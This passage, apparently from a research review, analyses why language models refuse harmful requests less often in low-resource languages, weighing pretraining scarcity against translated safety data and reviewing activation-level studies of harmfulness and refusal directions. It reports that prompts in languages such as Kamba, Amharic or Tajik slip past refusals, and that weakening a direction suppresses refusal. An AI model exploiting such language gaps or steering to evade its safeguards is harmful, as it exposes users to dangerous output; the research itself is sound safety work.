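2. After safety training on the same examples in every language, it is clearly safer in the high-resource ones.
3. Because the safety data was balanced, the difference must come from an earlier stage, where the low-resource languages had very little text.

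On this account, the gap appears only during safety training, because pretraining has left the model less able to learn safety in Igbo than in French. Extra Igbo safety data would then do little for a model pretrained on too little Igbo text. In the body of their paper, Shen and colleagues say that the gap in harmful answers "possibly" originates in scarce pretraining text. They are firmer in the abstract, and in the version they published at a conference that August they still describe the bottleneck as "rooted in the pretraining stage".

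### Equal rates in an untrained model

The base model's rates do support the first premise, but there was little room for a gap because a base model has had no training in refusal and rarely refuses in any language. Its rates therefore don't show in which languages it will learn to refuse faster once safety training begins.

The averages also hide differences between languages. The base model's harmful rate was 70% in French but 86% in English, which was higher than in every low-resource language except Hausa. On average, the base model was 5.6 points safer in the low-resource languages than in English. After SFT, it was 18.6 points less safe in them than in English, largely because the English rate had fallen to 52%.

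These rates count only relevant answers, which excludes most of the base model's answers. In Igbo, only 18% were relevant. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to fixed alternatives. This method would suit base models well because it does not require them to write a coherent answer.

Multiplying the harmful rate by the following rate in each language, and then averaging, gives the attack success rate over all prompts. This rate is about 25% in the high-resource languages and 20% in the low-resource ones for the base model, 22% and 20% after SFT, and 32% and 21% for the official chat model. By this measure, the low-resource languages were safer at every stage, and Meta's safety training made the high-resource languages less safe, because the chat model gave relevant answers to nearly all prompts where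 the base model had mostly given irrelevant ones. The harmful rate among relevant answers is still the better measure of caution, though here it often leaves out about two thirds or more of the answers.

The base model's rates of relevant answers are better evidence for a handicap from pretraining. Before any safety training, the model gave relevant answers to 33.0% of prompts in the high-resource languages and 24.8% in the low-resource ones. Bad translations of the prompts could have caused part of this difference too.

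### How balanced the safety data was

Shen and colleagues used the same examples in every language, but the quality of the examples varied. They used one translation model for the training data, the test prompts and the answers, and they acknowledge that its errors add noise. They also had no budget for a careful human evaluation. If the translation model garbles a harmful request in Kamba, the training teaches the language model to refuse a sentence that no Kamba speaker would write. The language model may then fail to refuse the real request, however much Kamba text was in its pretraining data.

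Later evidence makes this a serious possibility. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a safety model trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, which did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English data. They also cite a study of Hindi in which data quality mattered more than quantity. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Developers who want balanced safety data in such languages have little choice but to translate, and datasets with the same number of examples in each language can still differ greatly in quality between languages.

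Neither scarce text nor bad translation neatly explains the results by language. With multilingual SFT, the harmful rate fell by 20 points in Hausa, from 89% to 69%, which matches the average fall for high-resource languages. It fell by only 8 points in French and 1 in Kamba. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect a larger fall in Hausa than in French. The official chat model's harmful rate also fell more in Hausa (40 points) than in French (36 points).

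Shen and colleagues also ran SFT on English data alone, which helps show what the translated data added. English-only training halved the harmful rate in English, from 86% to 43%, but left the low-resource average almost unchanged at 79.6%. (The paper prints 81.6%, but its five rates average 79.6%.) Multilingual training lowered that average to 70.6%. Adding translated data reduced the harmful rate by 9.0 points in the low-resource languages, compared with 12.5 points in the four high-resource languages other than English. The multilingual set was also larger, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, but the 9.0-point reduction is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that training in lower-resource languages brings minimal improvement.

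SFT widened the gap by 10.2 points with English included (from 3.0 to 13.2) and by 6.7 points without it (from 5.2 to 11.9). English therefore accounts for about a third of the growth. It was the only language that needed no translation, and it made up about nine tenths of the pretraining text.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from safety training on Kamba alone, which did not reduce the harmful rate in Kamba (74% before, 75% after). We would expect this result if the model knew almost no Kamba, but also if the translated Kamba was mostly nonsense. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but training on a few hundred examples written by native speakers could have.

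### The reward model and the recipe

The RLHF result adds very little to the argument because the reward model was so poor. Given two answers, it picked the preferred one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. Guessing would get 50%, so in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Urdu, RLHF was rewarding the model more or less at random. Shen and colleagues tried a technique for strengthening the reward model, but it raised the low-resource figure only to 49.9%.

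Random rewards can undo earlier training. RLHF started from the SFT model and raised the low-resource harmful rate from 70.6% to 78.0%, reversing about three quarters of SFT's improvement. The high-resource rate also rose, from 57.4% to 66.0%. Shen and colleagues attribute the reward model's weakness to pretraining, because it was also built on a Llama model pretrained on little low-resource text. They may be right, but the reward model was also trained on the translated pairs. If translation made refusals and harmful answers harder to tell apart, even a reward model with perfect Kamba would have scored them less accurately.

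Model size is a weaker alternative explanation. A model with 7 billion parameters may have too little capacity for Igbo, but the gap was wider in GPT-4, a far larger model, than in any of the Llama models. Size could still help explain why the extra safety data achieved so little. The training method probably doesn't explain this. Shen and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters to save memory, and when they updated the whole model instead, the low-resource harmful rate was almost the same, at 70.0%.

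The safety training was weak in every language. More than half of the relevant English answers were still harmful after multilingual SFT, so the results of this one recipe can't establish how much safety data can help. At about the same time, Deng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that multilingual safety data substantially reduced ChatGPT's unsafe output. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports large safety gains outside high-resource languages from tuning less than 1% of a model's parameters.

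The official chat model had much stronger safety training, but it can't support the second premise. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe training it on a few thousand written demonstrations, followed by RLHF with about 100,000 safety examples. As Shen and colleagues point out, Meta did not reveal which languages these were in. Meta also tested the model only in English. If most of the examples were in English, the chat model's gap of 21.4 points is what the rival view predicts.

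### From a gap to scarce text

Even if the safety data was balanced and the gap is real, attributing the gap to scarce pretraining text requires knowing how much text each language had. Touvron and colleagues ran a language classifier over Llama 2's pretraining data and listed every language that made up at least 0.005% of the documents.

| Language | Share of documents (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 89.70 |
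| French | 0.16 |
| Chinese | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.13 |
| Portuguese | 0.09 |
| Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian, Urdu | not listed (each below 0.005) |

Another 8.38% had no identified language. Some of that is computer code, and some may be text in languages the classifier handles badly.

Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. If documents in each language were about equally long, these included about 3.2 billion tokens of French, 1.8 billion of Portuguese and fewer than 100 million of each low-resource language. Scarce pretraining data is therefore a plausible cause of the safety gap. But data was also scarce for the four other "high-resource" languages, which together made up about half of one per cent of the documents. *All Languages Matter* (2023) notes that a widely used language is not necessarily high-resource for a particular model. Multilingual SFT still lowered the average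 harmful rate in these four languages by 16.5 points.

A model may know a language well enough to learn safety in it without that language having a balanced share of the pretraining text. Llama 2 could learn some safety in Portuguese even though its pretraining mixture had about a thousand times as much English. If too little text was the obstacle in Igbo, the figures suggest that a developer would need to raise Igbo's share to perhaps 0.1%, far short of balance. We cannot tell from the experiment where such a threshold might be, because none of the ten languages has a share between 0.005% and 0.09%.

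Another kind of safety training transferred across languages in the same base model without any translated data. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic English texts. They then gave it the openings of toxic passages in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 55.5% to 21.4% on average. The test covered only languages that their automatic toxicity scorer supports, none of which has as little text available as Kamba. The task was also easier in one respect, since a model can avoid abusive words without working out what a request is for. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that Llama 2's lopsided pretraining generally prevents safety training from transferring between languages.

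According to Aziz and colleagues, models can internally separate harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages and still fail to refuse the harmful ones. They therefore call it incomplete to explain the safety gap by a model's failure to recognise harmful requests in a language it barely knows. Scarce text might also matter in a way the argument doesn't assume. Safety training would then have to connect existing recognition to refusal, and more pretraining text might not be necessary.

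### The ALMA comparison

Only one experiment in the paper changes the pretraining text. Shen and colleagues repeated their SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 that Xu, Kim and colleagues had trained further on text in several languages (*A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, 2023). If scarce text causes the gap, a model trained on more text in low-resource languages should benefit more from the same safety data.

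| After the same SFT | Llama 2 | ALMA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | 57.4 | 55.0 |
| Gap (points) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Following rate, low-resource (%) | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| Following rate, high-resource (%) | 37.8 | 40.0 |

The rates fell by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the gap between them did not change. Shen and colleagues take the lower rates as a sign that low-resource text in pretraining helps, but they give no margins of error. Even with 500 prompts per language, a fall of 2.4 points would be about one standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance.

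A bigger problem is that ALMA had no added text in the low-resource languages that Shen and colleagues tested. They credit it with low-resource text from Flores-200, a collection of translations that covers about 200 languages. Xu and colleagues trained ALMA in two stages. The first used 20 billion tokens of ordinary text: 22% Russian, 20% German, 19% Chinese, 17% English, 14% Czech and 8% Icelandic. The second used 58,000 human translations between English and the other five languages, some of them from Flores-200. Shen and colleagues used a checkpoint called ALMA-7B-Pretrain. Its developers state on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that it went through only the first stage, so it had no Flores-200 data. Even the second stage would not have added Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian or Urdu.

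The comparison gives a little evidence about balance. Xu and colleagues fixed English at one sixth of the mixture and sampled the other languages using the rule from the first section with α = 1/6. The effective number of languages was about 5.7 out of 6. If the dominance of English in itself made safety training work badly in other languages, training on nearly balanced text might have helped even languages that weren't in the mixture, but the gap did not change. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because 20 billion tokens is just 1% of Llama 2's original run.

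Shen and colleagues' surviving result is about safety data. In one small model, with translated examples and a weak recipe, equal numbers of safety examples in ten languages left a gap of 13.2 points. They have almost no evidence that a better pretraining mixture would have narrowed it. They could have tested this directly by giving Llama 2 and ALMA the same Icelandic safety data, and then the same harmful requests in Icelandic. Icelandic falls below the 0.005% cut-off in Llama 2's data but made up 8% of ALMA's further training. Xu and colleagues showed that this further training greatly improved the model's command of the languages it covered. After the first stage alone, its average score for translating out of English rose from 68.9 to 84.7 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

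## How models recognise and refuse harmful requests in different languages

Llama 2 still answered harmful requests in Kamba after Shen and colleagues' safety training, but its answers did not show why. The model may not have understood the requests, may have understood them without recognising that they were harmful, or may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. More Kamba text in pretraining is the natural remedy for a lack of understanding, but it could be needlessly expensive for the other two problems. Researchers have begun to distinguish these failures by examining activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

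### Understanding, harmfulness and refusal

To refuse a harmful Swahili request reliably, a model has to understand the request, represent it as harmful, and turn that representation into a refusal. Pretraining could contribute to each step. The model learns Swahili from Swahili text. It may learn to represent harm from text about poisons or fraud in any language, and that representation would also apply to Swahili if the model stores meaning in much the same form for every language. Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, but a refusal learned in English will presumably transfer more easily to a language that the model represents similarly to English.

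Researchers can check whether a model understands a request by asking it to summarise the request, as Nawal and colleagues did. It is harder to tell whether a model that gives a harmful answer failed to register the harm or registered it and answered anyway, because the output is the same in both cases. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference in the activations of three chat models. In a chat prompt, a few formatting markers follow the user's request. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last marker they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the models answered produced activations at the first of these positions similar to those for harmful requests they refused. The prompts were in English, so harm can register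 without producing a refusal even in the language with the most safety training.

### The harmfulness direction and score

A model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Let h(x) be the list for prompt x at one chosen layer and token position. A researcher averages h(x) over a set of harmful prompts to get μ_H, and over a set of harmless prompts to get μ_N. The harmfulness direction is the difference between these averages, scaled to length 1:

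v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖.

A prompt's harmfulness score is the projection of its activations onto this direction, s(x) = h(x) · v, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of h(x) and v and adding the results. A high score means the prompt's activations resemble those of the harmful set. Researchers can compute v from English prompts and then use it to score Swahili prompts, to test whether the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English also separates them in Swahili.

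The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every Swahili score drops by the same amount. The model might still refuse fewer Swahili prompts, because it could be refusing only when the score is above some level.

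Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, and it refuses any prompt that scores 3 or more. The table lists eight invented prompts.

| Prompt | Activations | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (6, 2) | 6.0 | Refuses |
| English, harmful | (4, 2) | 4.4 | Refuses |
| English, harmless | (2, −1) | 1.0 | Answers |
| English, harmless | (0, −1) | −0.6 | Answers |
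| Swahili, harmful | (3, 0) | 2.4 | Answers |
| Swahili, harmful | (1, 2) | 2.0 | Answers |
| Swahili, harmless | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | Answers |
| Swahili, harmless | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | Answers |

The English averages are (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). In both languages, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. But all the Swahili scores are below the threshold of 3, so the model refuses nothing in Swahili. Lowering the threshold to 2 would correct both Swahili errors without changing the English responses. Adding v to the activations of every Swahili prompt would do the same, because it raises each score by 1. Both fixes work because the model's activations already separate harmful Swahili prompts from harmless ones. If the harmful and harmless Swahili scores overlapped,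 no threshold would separate them, and the model would have to learn something new about Swahili.

The harmfulness direction computed from the Swahili prompts is almost the same as the English one, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A model can therefore have almost the same harmfulness direction in two languages but refuse harmful requests in only one of them.

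### Separation without refusal

Aziz and colleagues looked for this pattern in three real models, using the same prompts machine-translated into 23 languages. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl into ten high-resource languages (above 1%), seven medium-resource ones and six low-resource ones (below 0.1%). The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

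| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource (%) | Medium-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Harmless prompts refused, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

Refusal rates differ widely between models and between languages in the same resource tier. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili, more than Llama's average for the high-resource languages. Llama refused only 57.0% in Japanese, a high-resource language. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a harmless one.

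Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages, at the middle layer of each model where it most influenced refusal. Scores along this direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in all the other languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the other languages and well above 0.5 in all of them. As in the invented example, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, in all three models. Strengthening the direction in Qwen's activations restored many of the missing refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger increase. Weakening the direction makes models refuse less, so the direction helps produce refusals and isn't merely correlated with harm.

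High separation between harmful and harmless prompts doesn't show that the models understood them well. The harmful prompts came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so they differ in subject as well as in harm. A model might separate them by recognising the Amharic words for "bomb" and "steal", without understanding a full sentence. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in Amharic, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba, the three models scored between 23.0% and 34.5%, where guessing would score 25%. Gemma scored 28.9% in Swahili but refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in that language. Either a rough grasp of a request is often enough to refuse it, or the test understates Gemma's knowledge.

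Alternatively, the lower scores might be an internal sign of the model's failure to refuse rather than an explanation for it. Aziz and colleagues took activations at the final token, which comes after the formatting markers in the earlier work whose method they follow. If they did the same, the findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest that activations at this position reflect whether the model will refuse more than whether the request is harmful.

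Better-matched prompts help with the first of these problems. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), Kompella and Mahajan tested Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages, on 100 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a malicious prompt and a benign one on the same subject, which makes topic alone a less likely explanation for the results. In the model's middle layers, the harmfulness directions for five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the English one. The difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. So the model represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, but the signal is at least about a third weaker outside English.

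Refusal looked less shared across languages than recognition of harm. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of 128 specialised subnetworks at nearly every layer. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten subnetworks whose use was most closely associated with harmful prompts. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language in the middle layers, but at most two in the last layer. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was also almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Even so, strengthening the harmfulness direction while the model wrote its answer made it refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language prompts that it had previously answered, and only 4% of benign ones. Recognising harm therefore did contribute to refusal, but too weakly to trigger it reliably.

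Sarvam-30B's developers built it for Indian languages, but it still represents harm more strongly in English. However, nobody compared it with an otherwise similar English-centric model, which might represent harm even more weakly in Hindi or Tamil.

### What 32 examples of each kind achieve

If low scores are the main problem, a few examples in the target language should be enough to find the right threshold. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations for 4,000 prompts in the high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. When the classifier flags a prompt as harmful, a correction adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. The correction also treats the remaining prompts to limit over-refusal. The method does not change the model's parameters.

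The table gives average selectivity (the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones) in percentage points. The last column gives each model's selectivity in the high-resource languages without any correction.

| Model | Low-resource, no correction | High-resource examples only | With 32 + 32 target-language examples | High-resource, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 84.7 |
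| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 82.9 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 | 86.8 |

Qwen and Gemma made most of their improvement without any examples in the target language. Llama became less selective without such examples, because a threshold that worked in the high-resource languages was wrong for the others. Adding target-language examples improved Llama in all six languages. In Gemma, examples in one low-resource language helped the other five almost as much as they helped that language, but they transferred less well in Llama.

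By the averages in the table, the correction removed about two fifths of the difference in selectivity between low-resource and high-resource languages (20.5 of 52.8 points), so Aziz and colleagues overstate its effect when they say that a small budget of examples "closes most gaps". It removed about 60% of the difference in Gemma, but only about a quarter in Llama. A misplaced threshold therefore explains a substantial part of the problem in these models, though probably not most of it in Qwen or Llama.

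The harmful prompts that the models still failed to refuse after the correction suggest a different problem in each model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of these prompts, so better recognition would help most. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of them, but the model still did not refuse. Amharic was the extreme case. The classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts, yet Qwen failed to refuse more than half of all harmful prompts in the language even after being pushed to do so. Some of these responses may have been harmless nonsense, because the judge was told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. A model that can barely write Amharic may be unable to produce a recognisable refusal in it, even if it strongly represents the harm.

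### One direction for many languages

The prompts came from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which had reached a different diagnosis. The study tested several models, including the three that Aziz and colleagues later used, in 14 languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues computed the same difference of averages but called it a refusal direction, because they chose the layer and position by the effect on refusal. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, and the English one worked in almost all of them. Adding it to Gemma's activations stopped harmful prompts from succeeding in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the study, where Gemma still complied with 28% of harmful prompts, down from 58%.

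Wang and colleagues concluded that languages share the direction but that models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean clearer separation. Scores were 0.31 to 0.50 in English and 0.20 to 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese.

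Poor separation, measured this way, doesn't predict unsafe answers very well. Llama's silhouette score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen's score was also higher in Yoruba than in the other three non-English languages, although it complied far more often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts formed a tight group, which can raise the score even when the group lies close to the harmless prompts.

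The disagreement with Aziz and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the two measures use different information. A silhouette score uses distances across all the thousands of numbers in the activations, while the AUC uses only the position along one direction. If the prompts in the invented example had a third number that varied widely for reasons unrelated to harm, their silhouette score would drop sharply, but the harmfulness scores and the AUC would not change. Harmful and harmless prompts can therefore be widely spread and overlap, yet still be easy to tell apart along the right direction. Wang and colleagues describe refusal as "downstream" of recognising harm, and they warn that their findings may not hold for languages with very little data.

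### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026) followed up that warning in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* by testing three more languages in Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, before and after she added the English direction.

| Language | Not refused (%) | Not refused after adding the English direction (%) | Silhouette score |
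|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |

Belarusian behaved much like the languages in the earlier study. In Bashkir and Tajik, the English direction restored about half of the missing refusals, which is a large effect for a direction that the model supposedly doesn't share across languages. But directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little influence on refusal in either language, and the Bashkir direction had almost no influence in English.

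Ivanova concludes that the Tajik and Bashkir directions do not reliably influence refusal in any language, but the Tajik direction had about 63% of the largest possible effect in Belarusian and 30% in English. The method may also explain part of the weakness. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model showed no tendency to refuse. In a language where the model refuses only about one prompt in ten, the same filter would leave few prompts for computing a direction. The Bashkir direction also matched the English one better at layers later than the one Ivanova used, and the Tajik direction matched it better at earlier layers. The model may therefore carry a similar signal in these languages, but at different layers.

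Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Aziz and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 67.0% of harmful prompts in Persian, against about 8% for the 14-billion-parameter model in Tajik. The studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is far too large to come from the judges alone. Knowing Persian seems to help a model very little when the same words appear in another script, as we would expect if it fails to refuse because it doesn't understand the prompts well. However, Ivanova didn't test comprehension, and she checked the machine translations through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which was a weak check for Bashkir in particular.

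### The missing refusal signal in four African languages

The strongest evidence against a shared direction comes from Oppong and colleagues, who studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they took the difference between the average activations of harmful and safe prompts, r, without scaling it to length 1. They then calculated how much of the English difference it recovers:

retained signal = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%.

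In the invented example, the retained signal for Swahili is 66%. In the three real models measured, it was under 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. With literal translations, the retained signal was negative in six combinations, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average.

These results conflict directly with those of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Swahili and Amharic in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For Swahili in Qwen, Oppong and colleagues found a retained signal of −1.1%, while Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts clearly tended to score higher than harmless ones. The two teams used almost the same layer (16 and 15), so layer choice can't easily explain the difference.

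The choice of safe prompts probably can. Aziz and colleagues translated one set of harmless prompts into every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from separate collections, such as parallel English and Twi sentences for Twi and a general instruction dataset for Swahili. With separate collections, the difference between the harmful and safe averages also includes differences in subject, style or length, which can outweigh the effect of harm. In the invented example, if the safe Swahili prompts came from another source and averaged (1.5, 1.5), the retained signal would fall from 66% to 2%, even though the harmful prompts and their scores stayed the same.

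Oppong and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would begin with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the target language. It averaged about 1%, far below the refusal rates Aziz and colleagues measured from whole answers, such as 38.6% for Llama in Swahili. The two studies used different prompts, and 1% is better read as a lower bound because a list of fixed phrases misses refusals worded differently.

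They interpret their results as a failure to connect understanding with refusal. Their main example is Mistral's reply to a harmful request in Swahili, which they describe as coherent and as showing that the model clearly understood the language. But according to the annotation beside the example, the model failed to understand the literal version and had a limited understanding of the localised one, so a lack of understanding would explain the example just as well.

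Ivanova's evidence that the shared direction weakens in languages with very little text is the more convincing, because she used translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts throughout. The other results do not contradict hers. The direction carries over well to languages such as Chinese and Belarusian, somewhat less well to Swahili and Yoruba, and perhaps only partly to Bashkir and Tajik.

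### What each failure would need

The failures have different remedies, and a developer could find out which one applies before paying for new training.

| What the developer finds in a language | Most likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The model can't summarise the requests | More text in that language during pretraining |
| It can summarise them, but harmful and harmless scores overlap | Text or safety examples that teach the distinction in that language |
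| The scores separate but are too low | A few dozen examples to reset the threshold, or light post-training |
| The scores are high, but the model doesn't refuse | Examples of refusals in that language |

Only the first of these clearly favours the pretraining view, and even there more text does not always help. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version further pretrained on African languages. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the further training raised accuracy from 34.2% to 38.3% in Amharic, from 33.8% to 36.5% in Hausa and from 39.1% to 42.2% in Swahili, but lowered it from 65.6% to 58.0% in English. Accuracy in Twi did not improve, so a developer who used this training to try to make Llama safer in Twi would have seen no measurable gain in understanding.

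Harmful Swahili prompts may have low scores because Llama was pretrained on so little Swahili, even if 64 examples can partly correct the scores afterwards. A more balanced mixture might have produced higher scores from the start. The pretraining view could therefore be right about the cause of the gap even if the rival view is right about the most efficient way to reduce it.

None of these studies varied the pretraining mixture. Aziz and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl as a proxy for its share of the pretraining data. Oppong and colleagues came closest by including AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen with further pretraining on African languages and no safety tuning. In their plots, prompts in the African languages still mostly formed their own clusters, separate from the harmful English prompts. But they used this model only for plots and reading sample answers. They did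 not report a retained signal for it or compare it with the original Qwen under the same safety training.

The two-model experiment from the first section could supply the missing evidence if the researcher also measured harmfulness scores on matched Swahili prompts before and after the English safety training. If balance helps with recognition, the balanced model should separate harmful from harmless Swahili prompts better even before that training. If balance helps only with carry-over, the two models should have similar scores before training, and the English data should then increase Swahili refusals more in the balanced model.

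## Whether balance or a dominant language gives better transfer between languages

Transfer means that a model uses what it learned in one language when it processes another. If a balanced model transferred English safety training to Swahili better than an English-centric one, the most likely reason would be that balance improves transfer in general. Supporters of the pretraining view usually assume it does. Several teams have tested this by pretraining small models on controlled mixtures of languages, but they measured how well the models predicted text and answered questions, not whether they refused harmful requests.

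### Why balance could help or hurt

Balanced pretraining gives a model more text in small languages. More Swahili text, for example, should help it understand Swahili requests, and a model can hardly apply what it learned in English to a request it doesn't understand. A tokenizer built from balanced text would also fit more Swahili into the same number of tokens, though developers can choose a tokenizer separately from the pretraining mixture, as the Apertus team did.

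One argument against balance is that a model that has to learn a hundred languages equally well may have too few parameters to learn any of them well, since all the languages share the same parameters. Another is that a dominant language could help the model transfer what it learns to other languages. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, cite evidence that models do much of their internal processing in a form closest to their main language, and convert the result into the language of the prompt only in the last layers. A refusal learned in English might then apply to Swahili with little extra training. A balanced model might instead process each language separately, and would then have to learn to refuse in each.

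### Copies of English

Schäfer and colleagues tested the anchor argument on artificial copies of English. They gave every word piece in the tokenizer's vocabulary a second token number, and encoded each passage with either the original numbers or the new ones. This created two languages with identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common. Real languages differ far more, so the results are a rough upper limit on transfer without shared vocabulary. Most of the models had 85 million parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, and were trained on 1.2 billion tokens from books.

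The main measure was perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the pretraining loss from the first section, so lower is better. The researchers also calculated token efficiency, which compares a multilingual model with models trained on one language alone. If a multilingual model trained on 100 million tokens of a language predicts it as well as a monolingual model trained on 200 million, its efficiency in that language is 2. Training on the other languages helped if the efficiency is above 1 and hurt if it is below 1.

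The table includes two runs on real English and French, in which word pieces found in both languages shared a token. French perplexities cannot be compared with English ones.

| Mixture | Tokens in the rarer language | Perplexity in the rarer language | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English, 50/50 | 600 million (each) | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Two copies of English, 90/10 | 120 million | 32.8 | 2.08 |
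| Ten copies, 10% each | 120 million (each) | 35.7 | 1.67 |
| Ten copies, one with 50% | 67 million | 33.4 | 3.56 |
| English and French, 50/50 | 600 million (French) | 19.0 | 0.88 |
| English and French, 90/10 | 120 million (French) | 29.0 | 1.27 |

When the two copies were equally common, the model's perplexity in each was slightly higher (worse) than that of a model trained on 600 million tokens of one copy alone (26.1 against 25.3). But in the 90/10 mixture, the model did much better in the rarer copy than a monolingual model trained on the same 120 million tokens, which had a perplexity of 48.4.

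Token efficiency makes the imbalanced mixtures look better than they are. Suppose each token of the common copy is worth w tokens of the rarer one, whatever the mixture. In the 90/10 mixture, the model trains on nine tokens of the common copy for each token of the rarer one, so efficiency is 1 + 9w. In the 50/50 mixture, it is 1 + w. The 90/10 mixture's efficiency of 2.08 implies w is 0.12, which would give 1.12 for the 50/50 mixture. Most of the rise from 0.89 to 2.08 could come from the larger amount of other text per token, without any special benefit from dominance. The model also did worse on the rarer copy than it would have if that copy had made up half of the text (32.8 against 26.1).

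The runs with ten copies are better evidence for an anchor. In both runs, each rare copy was mixed with about 1.1 billion tokens of other copies. The model predicted the rare copies better when one copy made up half of all the text than when all ten had equal shares (33.4 against 35.7), although it trained on only 67 million tokens of each rare copy rather than 120 million. The benefit of concentrating the other text in one language therefore outweighed the loss of almost half of each rare copy's own text.

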